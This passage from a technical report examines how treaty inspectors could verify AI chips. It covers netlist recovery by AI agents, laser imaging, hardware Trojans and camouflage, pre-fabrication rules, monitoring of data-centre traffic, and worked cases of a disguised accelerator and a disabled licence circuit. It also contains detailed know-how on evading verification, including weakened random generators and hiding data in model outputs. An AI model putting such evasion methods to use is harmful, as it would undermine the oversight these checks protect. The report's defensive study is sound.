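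LOCA succeeded with 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. With the cheapest model, the median cost was less than a dollar. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an Intel 80386 processor in one of two runs. These circuits are about the size of a compliance circuit and far smaller than an accelerator.

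Such a tool could help an inspector review a declared design for backdoors. Efe and colleagues locked three small circuits by adding logic that kept each from working until it received a secret sequence of inputs. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the sequence from the netlist in 52 of 60 attempts. A hidden trigger in a declared netlist might be similarly easy to find, although these circuits had fewer than 1,000 gates before locking.

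Camouflage is harder for LOCA. The researchers gave the cell types in a 43-gate circuit false labels, then used simulation to narrow the labels' possible meanings to 379. Of the nine they tried, the true one produced the most compact code, but only by a small margin. They concluded that compactness alone cannot confirm what the hidden cells do.

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in the reverse situation, with a simulated chip but no netlist. The agents had six hours to rebuild each of 18 circuits by applying inputs to its pins and observing the outputs. The circuits had between 3,700 and 648,400 cells and included processors and AI accelerators. Of 648 attempts, 15.7 per cent passed every hidden test. The two best systems, based on GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in about 40 per cent of their attempts.

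Twenty-five attempts scored above 99 per cent without passing every test. An agent rebuilding a network circuit failed 25 of its 169 tests because it had never tried the broadcast address 255.255.255.255, which the original circuit handled as a special case. Nobody had hidden that behaviour, and an inspector who relied on testing at the pins could miss a deliberately hidden function even more easily. The netlist is therefore important for choosing what to test.

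### Seeing which transistors switch

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of a powered chip. The reflected light changes slightly with the electrical charge in each transistor. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes three ways to use this effect:

- **Laser voltage probing** holds the beam on one spot and reconstructs the signal there over time.
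- **Laser voltage imaging** scans an area and maps everything that switches at a chosen frequency.
- **Laser logic state imaging** shows transistors that are not switching. The operator stops the clock and makes the supply voltage ripple, which produces a signal from transistors that are on and little from those that are off.

The third method could in principle expose the covert NAND. When B is 0 in an ordinary NAND, the NMOS transistor connected to B is off and the PMOS transistor connected to B is on. In the covert version, the NMOS transistor is on and the PMOS transistor is off.

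In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) used this method on three FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Two were made on 28 nm processes and one on a 20 nm process. They varied the supply voltage, about 1 volt, by 150 to 200 millivolts roughly 80,000 times a second. They took images before and after changing the configuration and subtracted one from the other. The differences revealed changes to a single logic element, and also an untriggered Trojan of six gates. Two images of an unaltered design showed no clear difference.

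These comparisons used a reference image of a clean configuration, which an inspector might not have. Krachenfels and colleagues suggest that for ordinary chips, an analyst could compare the image with the layout file instead. They also expect the method to detect dopant changes and capacitor-based triggers like A2, but they could not test this because a factory has to build such changes into the chip.

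The method's resolution is a serious limitation on current chips. The beam was about 1 micrometre wide, which would cover roughly 80 transistors at a density of 100 million per square millimetre. An inspector could hold the surrounding signals steady, change only the suspect gate's input and subtract one image from the other, but the difference might be too faint to detect. At the slower scanning speeds used in the experiments, a million-pixel image would take about 55 minutes, so the method suits a short list of suspect gates.

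Keshavarz and colleagues combined laser measurements with the solver. Laser probing reads the values of signals inside the circuit, and a stronger laser pulse can force a signal to 0 or 1 to show what it affects. They assumed the analyst knew neither the gates' functions nor their connections. Under that assumption, even probing every gate output was not enough to recover the exact circuit, but also forcing signals could make this possible for small circuits. They analysed the method on an S-box, a small part of a cipher.

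#### Power wiring blocks the light

Chips with power wiring on the back have metal between the laser and the transistors. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, a conference paper from October 2026, says that laser voltage probing and photon emission, which detects the faint light from switching transistors, will no longer work on these chips. The paper proposes probing with an electron beam from the front. But the beam needs a clear path to each signal, and most high-performance chips will have more than ten metal layers in the way. An analyst would have to cut access holes with an ion beam, and the paper describes software for choosing where.

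Researchers at Nvidia and the X-ray company Sigray also expect infrared methods to become much less useful and are investigating X-rays as a replacement, according to quotes in Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices*. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel engineers have already developed a way to locate faults in chips with gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back. Probing these chips is therefore still possible, but the best equipment and expertise may belong to the companies under inspection.

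### When the chip's outputs can mislead

All the electrical tests depend on access to the circuit's internal state, which some circuits, such as Intel's random-number generator, don't provide. Without scan chains, the solver has to model several clock cycles at once, using one copy of the circuit for each. El Massad and colleagues outlined this approach but left testing it to future work.

A 64-bit counter running at 2 GHz takes 292 years to reach its final value, so a hidden function triggered by that value would never appear in an ordinary test. A tester can use a scan chain to load the final value directly.

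A scan chain can also give misleading results, because the signal that switches a chip into test mode could also switch a hidden circuit into harmless behaviour. *Opening the Doors to Dynamic Camouflaging* (2018) explains that the solver can reach a wrong answer if a chip's gates change function between tests, because it treats all the outputs as coming from one fixed circuit. An inspector could repeat tests at different times and compare the results with the chip's behaviour in normal operation. The inspector could also trace the test-mode signal in the images and ask the state to explain any connection that the scan chain doesn't need.

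The list of possible functions may also be incomplete. If none of the listed functions fits the outputs, the solver reports a contradiction, so the inspector knows something is missing. But a wrong function can also fit. A covert NAND with input B disabled outputs 1 for both 00 and 01, just as a true NAND does, so the two tests at the start of this section would identify it as a NAND. Input 10 distinguishes the two. Keshavarz and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing each two-input gate any of its 16 possible functions, which makes the search much larger. Even the full list doesn't cover changes outside the logic, such as Becker and colleagues' power-leak Trojan.

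Rare triggers are the hardest case for testing without a netlist. If a hidden function responds to one 64-bit value, a billion random tests a second for a year would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it. If the trigger's gates appear in the netlist, a solver may be able to calculate that value. For an analog trigger like A2, the inspector would have to look for the capacitor instead.

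## Rules agreed before fabrication that make concealment harder

Electrical tests work best on a chip with scan chains and an accurate netlist, and image comparison works best when no two cells look alike. The inspected state normally makes these choices before production starts. A treaty could instead set conditions while the design can still change. Most of the rules below adapt ideas from research on hardware Trojans, and applying them to a treaty is an inference.

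| Rule | Concealment it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No look-alike cells | An ordinary cell swapped for another with the same contacts | Altered dopants or contacts, and cells from outside the library |
| A minimum visible difference between cells | Near matches that noise can hide | The same |
| Disclosure of the cell library and mask list | Undeclared cells and extra masks | False records |
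| No unexplained implant or insulating steps | Always-on transistors, dummy contacts and false vias | New openings in masks that the process already uses |
| Dies chosen by the inspector | Clean samples prepared for inspection | Changes to only a few chips |
| Working chips with test access | A gate that performs the wrong function, whatever the cause | Rare triggers and changes outside the logic |

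### Banning look-alike cells

Dorschel and colleagues banned the five pairs of cells whose contacts match exactly and measured the effect on their 28 nm layout of the Ibex processor. The pairs involve nine cell types with eight variants each, so the ban required 72 constraints in the design software. Area rose by 0.013 per cent and power by 0.022 per cent, while timing worsened by 0.047 per cent. In a compliance circuit of 10,000 gates, the extra area would be about that of one gate.

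The ban adds little overhead partly because designers can build most logic functions in several ways. Storage elements would be harder to replace, but Dorschel and colleagues found little risk of confusing them with other cells. The overhead might be higher for an AI accelerator, because the Ibex layout had to run at only 50 MHz, which leaves the design software plenty of slack, and because the adders inside multiplication circuits rely heavily on XOR gates. A treaty could avoid most of this overhead by applying the ban only to the compliance circuit and the logic it controls.

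The ban has to cover both cells in a pair. If it covered only XNOR, a factory could still put an XNOR where the layout declares an XOR. If it covers both, the declared layout contains neither, so a factory that still uses an XNOR from its library must put it where the layout declares some other cell. The XNOR's contacts will not match that cell's, so the comparison software can flag it.

Near matches remain a problem, because the next five pairs at 28 nm scored 0.99. Dorschel and colleagues therefore want factories to build a minimum visible difference between cell types into future libraries. At the very least, no two cell types should share a contact pattern. A treaty would do better to require a minimum number of differing contacts than to limit the similarity score, because one extra contact lowers the score to 0.9 if nine others match, but only to 0.99 if 99 others match.

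If the software misread each contact in 1 per cent of pictures, and these errors were independent, it would confuse two cells that differ by one contact about once in 100 pictures. Confusing cells that differ by three contacts would take at least two errors, which would happen in about three of every 10,000 pictures. Dorschel and colleagues did not measure the drawbacks of a stricter rule. Factories would have to redraw some cells, so the rule could apply only to new libraries.

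#### When the factory is the suspect

Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest design and an attacker who can only exchange cells from the factory's own library. Such an attacker could be a dishonest employee or someone who tampers with the files on their way to the factory. An inspected state that controls the factory has more options. It can keep an allowed cell's contacts and change the dopants beneath them, as in Becker and colleagues' Trojan, or use the dummy contacts of a covert gate. It can also draw a new cell that isn't in any library, or hand over a false library file.

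The ban is still useful against such a state because it removes the easiest method, which needs no unusual manufacturing. It also shortens the inspector's list of doubtful gates, which leaves more time for the slower dopant and contact tests on other cells.

### Disclosing the library, the masks and the production steps

Some kinds of concealment, such as covert gates and magnesium wiring, need extra manufacturing steps. A treaty could require the state to list every mask, every implant step (which adds dopants to the silicon) and every step that deposits an insulator, and to state the purpose of each.

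Such a list would change what the inspector has to prove. If a cross-section revealed a thin insulating film inside a contact, the inspector would otherwise have to show that the film alters the gate's function and is not legitimate camouflage. Under the rule, an undeclared film found in the same place on several dies would itself be a violation.

The list would not expose a Trojan like Becker and colleagues', which makes new openings in an existing mask, so the state would also have to disclose the shapes on the dopant masks.

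Factories have strong commercial reasons to refuse. *ZTEE*, an essay from Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation that wants users to be able to check their chips, explains that factories keep their cell libraries and process data secret. Their confidentiality agreements also stop customers from publishing layouts made with those libraries. When the essay appeared, the most advanced process with open design data was 130 nm, far behind the process used for any current AI chip.

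The essay suggests giving the secret files to a small group of verifiers, who would state publicly only that the layout follows from the public netlist and the factory's library, and that images of the chip match the layout. One honest member could expose a false statement, but Flashbots concedes that letting the factory choose the group would limit trust in it. Under a treaty, each side could appoint some of the members.

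*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral verification authorities for the same purpose. It concludes that no single technique protects a chip well enough, and suggests reserving the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage.

Governments already write rules of this kind for their own chips. The US National Security Agency (NSA) keeps a list, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, that includes two reports on custom chips dated 25 August 2026. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, including design software and circuits bought from other companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other gives best practices for the first of three planned levels of assurance. These reports show that a buyer can set conditions on design and manufacture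 in advance, but not that a rival state would accept them.

### Choosing the dies and keeping some of them working

Disclosed files are of little use if the state can decide which chips the inspector sees. The inspector should choose the sample at random, preferably from finished chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists swapping the die inside a chip's package among known supply-chain attacks. A sample taken from the wafer would miss a die swapped later, so some samples should come from data centres.

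Inspectors need a complete list of chips to draw a random sample. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC very probably has one. Chipmakers commonly burn a unique identifier into each die, usually with tiny electrical fuses. An inspector could pick identifiers at random from the factory's record and ask to see those chips. A state with its own factory could keep a false record, so the inspector would also have to compare the list with wafer counts and chips found in use.

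The treaty should also guarantee a supply of working chips, with scan chains that reach the compliance circuit. Flashbots warns that scan chains give attackers more ways to extract a chip's secrets, so the parties could agree to test the sampled chips before anyone loads secret keys into them.

Another rule could require several copies of a circuit to perform the same calculation, as Flashbots suggests, so that an attacker must alter more gates. If three copies of a licence check decided by majority vote, altering one copy would not change the decision. The state would have to alter two copies or the circuit that counts the votes, and the inspector could examine that small circuit most closely.

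Inspectors might also be able to detect larger changes without destroying the chip. Flashbots favours infrared images taken through the back of the chip, which show gaps between groups of transistors but not the wiring. A circuit that recognises one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 400 transistors would fill a square 2 micrometres wide. That is close to the limit of infrared imaging, and power wiring on the back would block the view. Flashbots expects dopant changes to be among the hardest for this method to detect.

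### Agreeing on a finding when the analysis destroys the chip

An inspector who reports an altered gate may have destroyed the only chip that proves it. The state could say that the images were forged, came from another chip or show damage done in the laboratory. The notes from a workshop of cryptography researchers, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, address this problem for buyers who do not trust a chip's manufacturer. The participants did not produce a protocol but identified several difficulties that would also arise under a treaty.

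A laboratory might be able to stop the analysis halfway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence, but it would have to prove which chip the remains came from. A chip normally proves its identity with a secret key, which it cannot do once it stops working. The notes suggest using a physical watermark instead. The identifier burned into each die might also work if its fuses leave visible marks. Both parties could read it electrically before the analysis, then look for the same pattern on the opened die.

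How much evidence survives an inspection depends on the method. Backside imaging leaves the contacts and all the metal layers in place, so a second laboratory could photograph a suspected cell again and then trace its wiring. A cut through a dummy contact uses up that contact, but the laboratory can keep the exposed face or thin slice. An etch that removes the transistors leaves much less to re-examine.

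A treaty inspector has an advantage that the workshop did not discuss, because evidence of a change in the masks survives on every other chip made from them. The parties could use this as follows:

1. The inspector selects several dies, and both parties record their identifiers and seal them.
2. The laboratory analyses some and leaves the others sealed.
3. If it finds a mismatch, both parties watch as a laboratory examines the same position on a sealed die.

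The third step would expose forged pictures and rule out most accidental false alarms. If the improved comparison method's 91 false alarms at 28 nm fall at random, the chance that any of them would recur in the same cell on a second chip is about 0.6 per cent. On a chip with a billion cells, there would be about 62,000 false alarms, of which about four would recur in the same cell on a second chip. Errors caused by the design of a cell, rather than by dust or noise, would recur on every chip and need another kind of test.

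This procedure fails if the state altered only a few chips, or if the disputed feature is a fuse that the factory sets separately on each chip. Flashbots worries that someone could frame a manufacturer in such cases, because a picture does not prove which chip it shows. It considers microscopes that digitally sign their images, but the parties would then have to trust the chips inside the microscopes. The workshop's alternative is to analyse chips in public, as in a vote recount. For a chip full of trade secrets, it would be more realistic to have observers from both sides in a closed laboratory.

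#### Testing the laboratory

The workshop participants also worried that careless laboratories might pass chips without inspecting them properly. They suggested planting deliberately altered chips among the samples and recording a sealed list of them in advance. This requires the manufacturer's help, which creates another opportunity to cheat. The notes leave open what should happen if a laboratory misses a planted chip or flags one that is not on the list.

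Altering the layout instead of the chip would avoid the first problem. Puschner and colleagues tested their own method this way, and a neutral body could do the same by giving a laboratory a layout with secret changes. If the laboratory found all of 300 random changes, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of changes of that kind. But a test with swapped cells would not measure how well the laboratory detects dopant changes or dummy contacts. Someone would have to make real test chips to measure that.

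### Watching the data instead of the silicon

These rules cannot alter chips already in data centres. Some researchers would rather not rely on the chips at all. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises the field to give very low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. The paper proposes treating the inspected state's chips as untrusted, recording the data that enters and leaves them, and repeating a sample of their calculations elsewhere.

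Devices called network taps copy the traffic on each monitored link and compute hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if the data changes. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the state keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the state must send the matching data to computers in a sealed room in its data centre. These computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the declared calculation. If the result differs from the recorded output, the parties investigate.

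Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that rerunning calculations needs computing equipment that all parties trust, which they called "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid that need by having each side, and preferably a third party, bring its own computers. Glass splitters give all the computers the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match. A small trusted computer can also give the heavy calculations to an untrusted AI chip, as long as it withholds the state's claimed answer from the chip, which then cannot fake a match without doing the calculations.

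Random checks are far cheaper here than in a chip laboratory, because each one uses some computing time and destroys nothing. If 3,000 checks find no errors, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the state misreported at most 0.1 per cent of the recorded work, however large the data centre. Camouflage is also much less useful, because the system does not depend on a licence check or any other circuit inside the suspect chip.

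#### Objections to the approach

Cankaya argues against trusting silicon partly by citing Becker and colleagues' Trojan as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. The experiment by Sugawara and colleagues shows that this overstates the difficulty, at least at 180 nm. The history of nuclear arms control supports the argument better. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

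Baker and colleagues explain that taps close to individual AI chips capture the most information, but must handle enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. Taps further out are easier to run but reveal less. Cankaya and colleagues put theirs at the edge of the data centre, where they could hash all the traffic. This makes it hard to get the results of a hidden calculation out, but does not stop the calculation.

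Even then, some information could escape inside legitimate answers. Reruns of a language model can differ slightly because of rounding, so the checks have to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the unit of text that a model produces. For 200,000 processors that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

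At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out in less than three days in the worst case, where the cheater controls every output. Exact reruns would prevent this. The researchers note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their gateway in software at about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits per second. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up traffic at that speed, so the gap looks like an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one.

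### What inspectors would still have to examine

Watching the data moves physical inspection from the chip to its surroundings. Cankaya's design depends on the following checks.

| What inspectors check | How often | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People and devices entering or leaving the data centre | Continuously | Someone could carry data out or tamper with equipment |
| Cables and the outer perimeter | Continuously | A hidden link would bypass the taps |
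| Radio and sound from the servers | Continuously, with sensors | Either could carry data past the taps |
| Glass splitters and one-way optical links | In random samples | Both parties rely on these parts |
| The origin of the taps and checking computers | In random samples | One side could replace the other's equipment |

The splitters are much easier to inspect than a processor. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, with no logic in which to hide anything, and a microscope is enough to check it. If a check requires destroying a splitter, the inspectors can take it to a laboratory and plug in a replacement.

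Each party must still trust the chips in its own equipment. Cankaya proposes that each side use only chips it made itself, and regards all others as untrustworthy even after inspection. A state without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally or examine the chips it buys with the methods described above. The taps perform a simple, fixed task, so older chips that are easier to image might be enough, though this is an inference.

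The approach also covers only the data centres that inspectors know about, because Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared computing power out of scope. A state could install AI accelerators in an unmonitored building and describe them as network or storage chips. Scher and Thiergart would deal with this by tracking chips from the factory onwards, but someone must first decide which chips count as AI chips, and images can help with that.

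Images could also support checks inside a monitored data centre. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for samples of it, to show that no space remains for a hidden program. This works only if the inspector knows how much memory the machine has. Similarly, comparing declared work with a chip's capacity would miss hidden work if the state had understated that capacity. Memory blocks and arrays of multiplication circuits are large and repetitive, so an inspector could count them in images of a few sampled chips without working out what every gate does.

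## Two worked cases: a disguised accelerator and a disabled compliance circuit

A state may break rules agreed before fabrication, so an inspector still has to judge particular chips. In the first of two invented cases, a state declares a large AI accelerator to be a network switch. In the second, it declares the accelerator honestly but disables the licence circuit that the treaty requires. Camouflage helps the state far more in the second case, because the state has to disguise only a few cells instead of millions.

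All the estimates below are illustrative. They scale up figures from older processes and small test circuits to the size of a current chip, and nobody has carried out either inspection.

### Case one: an accelerator declared as a network switch

Nvidia's Rubin processor is a useful model because Nvidia has published so much about it. Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors on two dies, with 224 "streaming multiprocessors", the repeated blocks that do the calculations. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at about 800 square millimetres. It also counts 124 of these blocks per die in Nvidia's schematic, or 248 in all, and says the extra blocks are there to tolerate defects. An inspector who counted blocks in an image would therefore estimate a capacity about 11 per cent above the product's specification.

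According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, each block can multiply and add 32,768 pairs of 4-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs 25 per cent faster than the previous generation's 1.9 GHz, or at about 2.4 GHz. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, the whole processor performs

224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

This agrees with the 35 petaflops that SemiAnalysis reports. An inspector who knew what one block did, how many blocks the chip had and its clock speed could estimate the chip's capacity without help from the state.

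Camouflaged gates would do little to prevent the count.

| Visible feature | In Rubin | Why camouflaged gates do not hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated arithmetic blocks | 124 on each die | They change what a gate does, but the pattern still repeats |
| Memory arrays | Two large cache blocks on each die | Dense grids of storage cells look unlike ordinary logic |
| Memory interfaces | Connections to eight stacks of fast memory, carrying up to 22 terabytes a second | They have to meet the memory stacks outside the die |
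| Total area | About 1,600 square millimetres | Camouflage can only add to it |

#### The area that camouflage would need

Suppose that the state camouflages half the gates in an 800 square millimetre design with the older cells based on dummy contacts. If the overhead of 150 per cent that Patnaik and colleagues estimate held at this scale, the design would grow to

800 × 2.5 = 2,000 square millimetres

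Current lithography machines can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. The state would need at least three dies to replace one.

That is expensive but not impossible, since Rubin already joins two dies of nearly the maximum size. Disguising both would take about 4,000 square millimetres, or at least five dies. HWCooling mentions reports that Nvidia cancelled a four-die version because of technical problems, which suggests that joining so many is hard even for the leading company. Power would also be a problem, because HWCooling expects Rubin to draw more than 1,000 watts even without the disguise, and Patnaik and colleagues estimate that disguising a circuit adds 150 per cent to its power as well.

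The figure of 2,000 square millimetres is probably too high, because a state would have no reason to camouflage the memory arrays. If logic filled only half the die, the total would be 1,400 square millimetres. Even so, an 800 square millimetre die can grow by only 58 square millimetres, enough to camouflage half the gates in about 39 square millimetres of logic, or 5 per cent of the die.

Covert gates almost remove this limit. The table applies the results that Shakya and colleagues obtained on small circuits to the same die.

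| Disguise | Extra area | Resulting area (mm²) | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy-contact cells for half the gates | 150% | 2,000 | 3 |
| Covert gates in place of a fifth of the inverters | Less than 1% | Less than 808 | 1 |
| Dummy inputs on about half the gates | 19% | 952 | 2 |

The last option also increased the test circuit's delay by 53 per cent. A Rubin processor slowed by that much would fall from 35 to about 23 petaflops, so the state would need about 50 per cent more chips to do the same work. It might accept that, so an inspector can't rely on size to rule out covert gates in an accelerator.

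However, covert gates would not make the accelerator look like a network switch. Each die would still contain more than a hundred large, matching blocks, and the 112 in use would perform about 3.7 million multiplications per clock cycle. The state could disguise what the gates inside a block do, but it would still have to explain why a switch needs so many copies of that block.

#### Disputing what the blocks do

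The state has a cheaper option than camouflage. It can admit that the blocks exist and dispute what they do.

It might say that the blocks process radio signals, which also takes a great deal of multiplication. This excuse is irrelevant if the treaty counts any chip above a certain performance as an AI chip. If the definition depends on purpose, images can't settle the dispute, because the same arithmetic serves both uses.

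Alternatively, the state might deny that the blocks multiply at all and say that commercial camouflage only makes them look as if they do. An inspector can test this on a working chip. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, so a circuit that multiplies two of them has only 256 possible inputs, and an inspector with access through scan chains can try them all. If the circuit gives the right product every time, it is a multiplier. Two 16-bit numbers have 4.3 billion combinations, but a few dozen random ones would be enough to recognise a multiplier.

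The state could refuse access to the scan chains, or build a test mode that makes the block behave differently. The inspector can then use slower imaging, which is practical because the block repeats the same circuit many times. Suppose one multiplier and its adder contain 1,000 gates. At the rate measured on the 180 nm test chip, reading their dopants would take about 83 images, or 14 minutes on one microscope. The inspector could then check whether the other copies look the same.

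A state might alter only some copies. If the inspector read 300 copies chosen at random and found no differences, they could be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of the copies differ. Imaging them would take about 70 hours, assuming the contrast seen at 180 nm is still visible on a current process.

#### Which step would expose the accelerator

A survey of one opened die at low magnification would most likely expose this deception. If the 124 blocks covered half of an 800 square millimetre die, each would occupy about 3 square millimetres, large enough to see through an optical microscope. The inspector could ask the state to explain the pattern without identifying any gates, then test one block electrically to check the explanation.

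A chip without a wide memory interface may still be an AI accelerator. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes the Rubin CPX, a single-die AI chip that Nvidia designed for the stage in which a language model reads its prompt. The chip favours computing power over memory bandwidth, so an inspector who looked mainly for memory connections could misjudge it.

Some chips could still pass because of how the treaty defines an AI chip. If a state divided the 800 square millimetre die into eight, each piece would have about 15 of the repeated blocks. An inspector would still see the pattern, but each chip might fall below a limit on total performance. A limit on performance density, which Scher and Thiergart also borrow from export controls, would still cover these chips, because dividing a die does not change its performance per square millimetre.

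A chip that did its arithmetic inside the memory arrays would be harder to recognise, since a survey might show only memory. The inspector would have to examine the circuits within and around the arrays. This is an inference, and none of the imaging experiments tested such a chip.

### Case two: a licence circuit that has no effect

O’Gara and colleagues include offline licensing among the functions that compliance circuits could perform. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a detailed design for it, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending data in one direction or another. It works as follows:

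1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs the nonce with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises.
5. Every operation lowers the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the operation that it controls.

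Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. At Rubin's average density of 210 million transistors per square millimetre, one block would cover about 190 square micrometres, and 10,000 blocks would cover about 2 square millimetres.

#### Why a small function is easier to hide

A state concealing an accelerator has to explain millions of multipliers, but to defeat a licence check it may need to change only the few gates that deliver the final decision. Dorschel and colleagues had to swap two cells at 28 nm, and three at 65 nm, to make a processor approve every request. Changes this small add no noticeable area and leave no large pattern to explain.

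They are also too small for most electrical measurements of a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* says that side-channel analysis, which looks for unexpected power use or similar effects, can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the surrounding design. One Rubin die has about 168 billion transistors, so the smallest detectable Trojan would have 17 million to 168 million transistors. In a security block of 40,000 transistors, it would have 4 to 40. Side-channel analysis could therefore be useful if the inspector could run one block while the rest of the chip stayed idle.

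Adding a circuit to detect tampering would not solve the problem. The same paper warns that a dishonest factory can alter that circuit too, so that it never raises an alarm.

Petrie counters tampering by repeating the block, so that someone who obtained a finished chip would have to disable most of the copies without damaging the logic beside them. This protects less well against a state that controls the design, because one change to the block's master layout appears in every copy. Petrie considers states that take part in design and manufacturing, and recommends auditing the final layout and imaging a sample of chips.

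The repetition also helps an inspector. If the state has to disable more than half the blocks to make the chip usable, five blocks chosen at random have at least a 97 per cent chance of including an altered one. The inspector still has to recognise the alteration. Petrie also suggests putting several different block designs on each chip, in which case the inspector should sample each design separately.

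#### One square millimetre or eight hundred

A small function helps the state, but it also leaves the inspector little silicon to examine, which partly offsets that advantage. The table scales up the 28 nm results of Puschner and colleagues, who examined 0.962 square millimetres, and the improved comparison by Dorschel and colleagues.

| At the 28 nm study's rates | 1 mm² block | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
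| False alarms, original method | About 370 | About 300,000 |
| False alarms, improved check for replaced cells | About 110 | About 90,000 |
| SEM imaging on one microscope | 37 hours | 30,000 hours |
| Review of the original method's alarms, at one minute each | 6 hours | 5,000 hours |

One laboratory could examine the block in a week, while the whole die would occupy a microscope for more than three years.

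A square millimetre is a generous allowance for a compliance circuit. On a chip as dense as Rubin, it would hold about 50 million gates, or roughly 30 times as many cells as the 28 nm sample. If each cell were as likely to cause a false alarm, there might be 30 times as many false alarms. But one of Petrie's blocks has only about 10,000 gates and would produce two or three false alarms at that rate. The blocks are scattered across the die, so the inspector would use the declared layout to find them, then image each chosen block and the wires leading out of it.

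#### Faults that a simple test exposes

Testing a working chip would expose many ways of disabling the circuit within minutes. The inspector would start with no licence, then try false and expired ones.

| Fault | Simple test | Does the test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The block approves everything, or nothing connects it to the logic it should control | Switch the chip on without a licence | Yes, because the chip runs |
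| The signature check accepts forgeries | Submit many altered licences | Yes, if the check accepts any of them |
| The allowance never falls | Permit a small number of operations, then request more | Yes, because the chip continues |
| Some calculations bypass the security blocks | Run varied programs without a licence | Only if a program uses the unprotected path |
| A hidden trigger opens the block | Any of the tests above | No, unless the test happens to include the trigger |
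| The random numbers are predictable | Any of the tests above | No, because every licence check works correctly |

The altered processor that Dorschel and colleagues designed has the first of these faults.

Petrie recommends checking the layout for unprotected paths by making sure that several security blocks guard every route for data and calculation. An inspector would have to trace the metal layers to confirm this on the chip.

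#### When the fault needs a trigger

A hidden trigger would let the licence check work normally until the chip received a secret signal. This trigger would need many more altered cells than a block that approves everything, because just recognising one 64-bit value takes more than 100 gates.

Each extra altered cell gives the inspector another chance to detect the change. Suppose that comparison with the declared layout has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing each altered cell. The chance of finding at least one would be about 10 per cent with two altered cells, but more than 99 per cent with 100. These figures assume that detections are independent, which they would not be if the state used the same look-alike pair throughout.

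If the state included the trigger in the declared layout, comparing the images with that layout would not reveal it. The inspector would then have to use a solver to search for an input that opens the block without a valid licence, and check the images for the capacitor of an analog trigger like A2.

#### Why a weakened generator is harder to catch

Licences that depend on random numbers are only as good as the generator. Petrie calculates that a 128-bit nonce has a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ of matching any earlier licence. The calculation assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. (This comes to 3.65 trillion licences, a tenth of the total in the paper, so the true chance is even smaller.)

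Now suppose the generator had only 32 unpredictable bits, as in Becker and colleagues' dopant Trojan, and that every block had the same weakness. There would be about 4.3 billion possible nonces, and the authority would issue 2 billion licences a day. After a week, a new nonce would have about a 96 per cent chance of matching an earlier one. The chip's owner could then reuse an old licence instead of asking for a new one.

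The block would still pass every test in the table above, because it would reject forged licences and count its allowance correctly. The numbers would also pass standard statistical tests, as those from Becker and colleagues' generator did.

But an inspector can look for repeats. Among N nonces, the expected number of matching pairs is about

N² / (2 × 2ⁿ)

where n is the number of unpredictable bits. With n = 32, a collection of 200,000 nonces would contain between four and five matching pairs on average, and would have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. A healthy 128-bit generator would produce none. A chip with a thousand blocks could supply that many nonces in 200 restarts.

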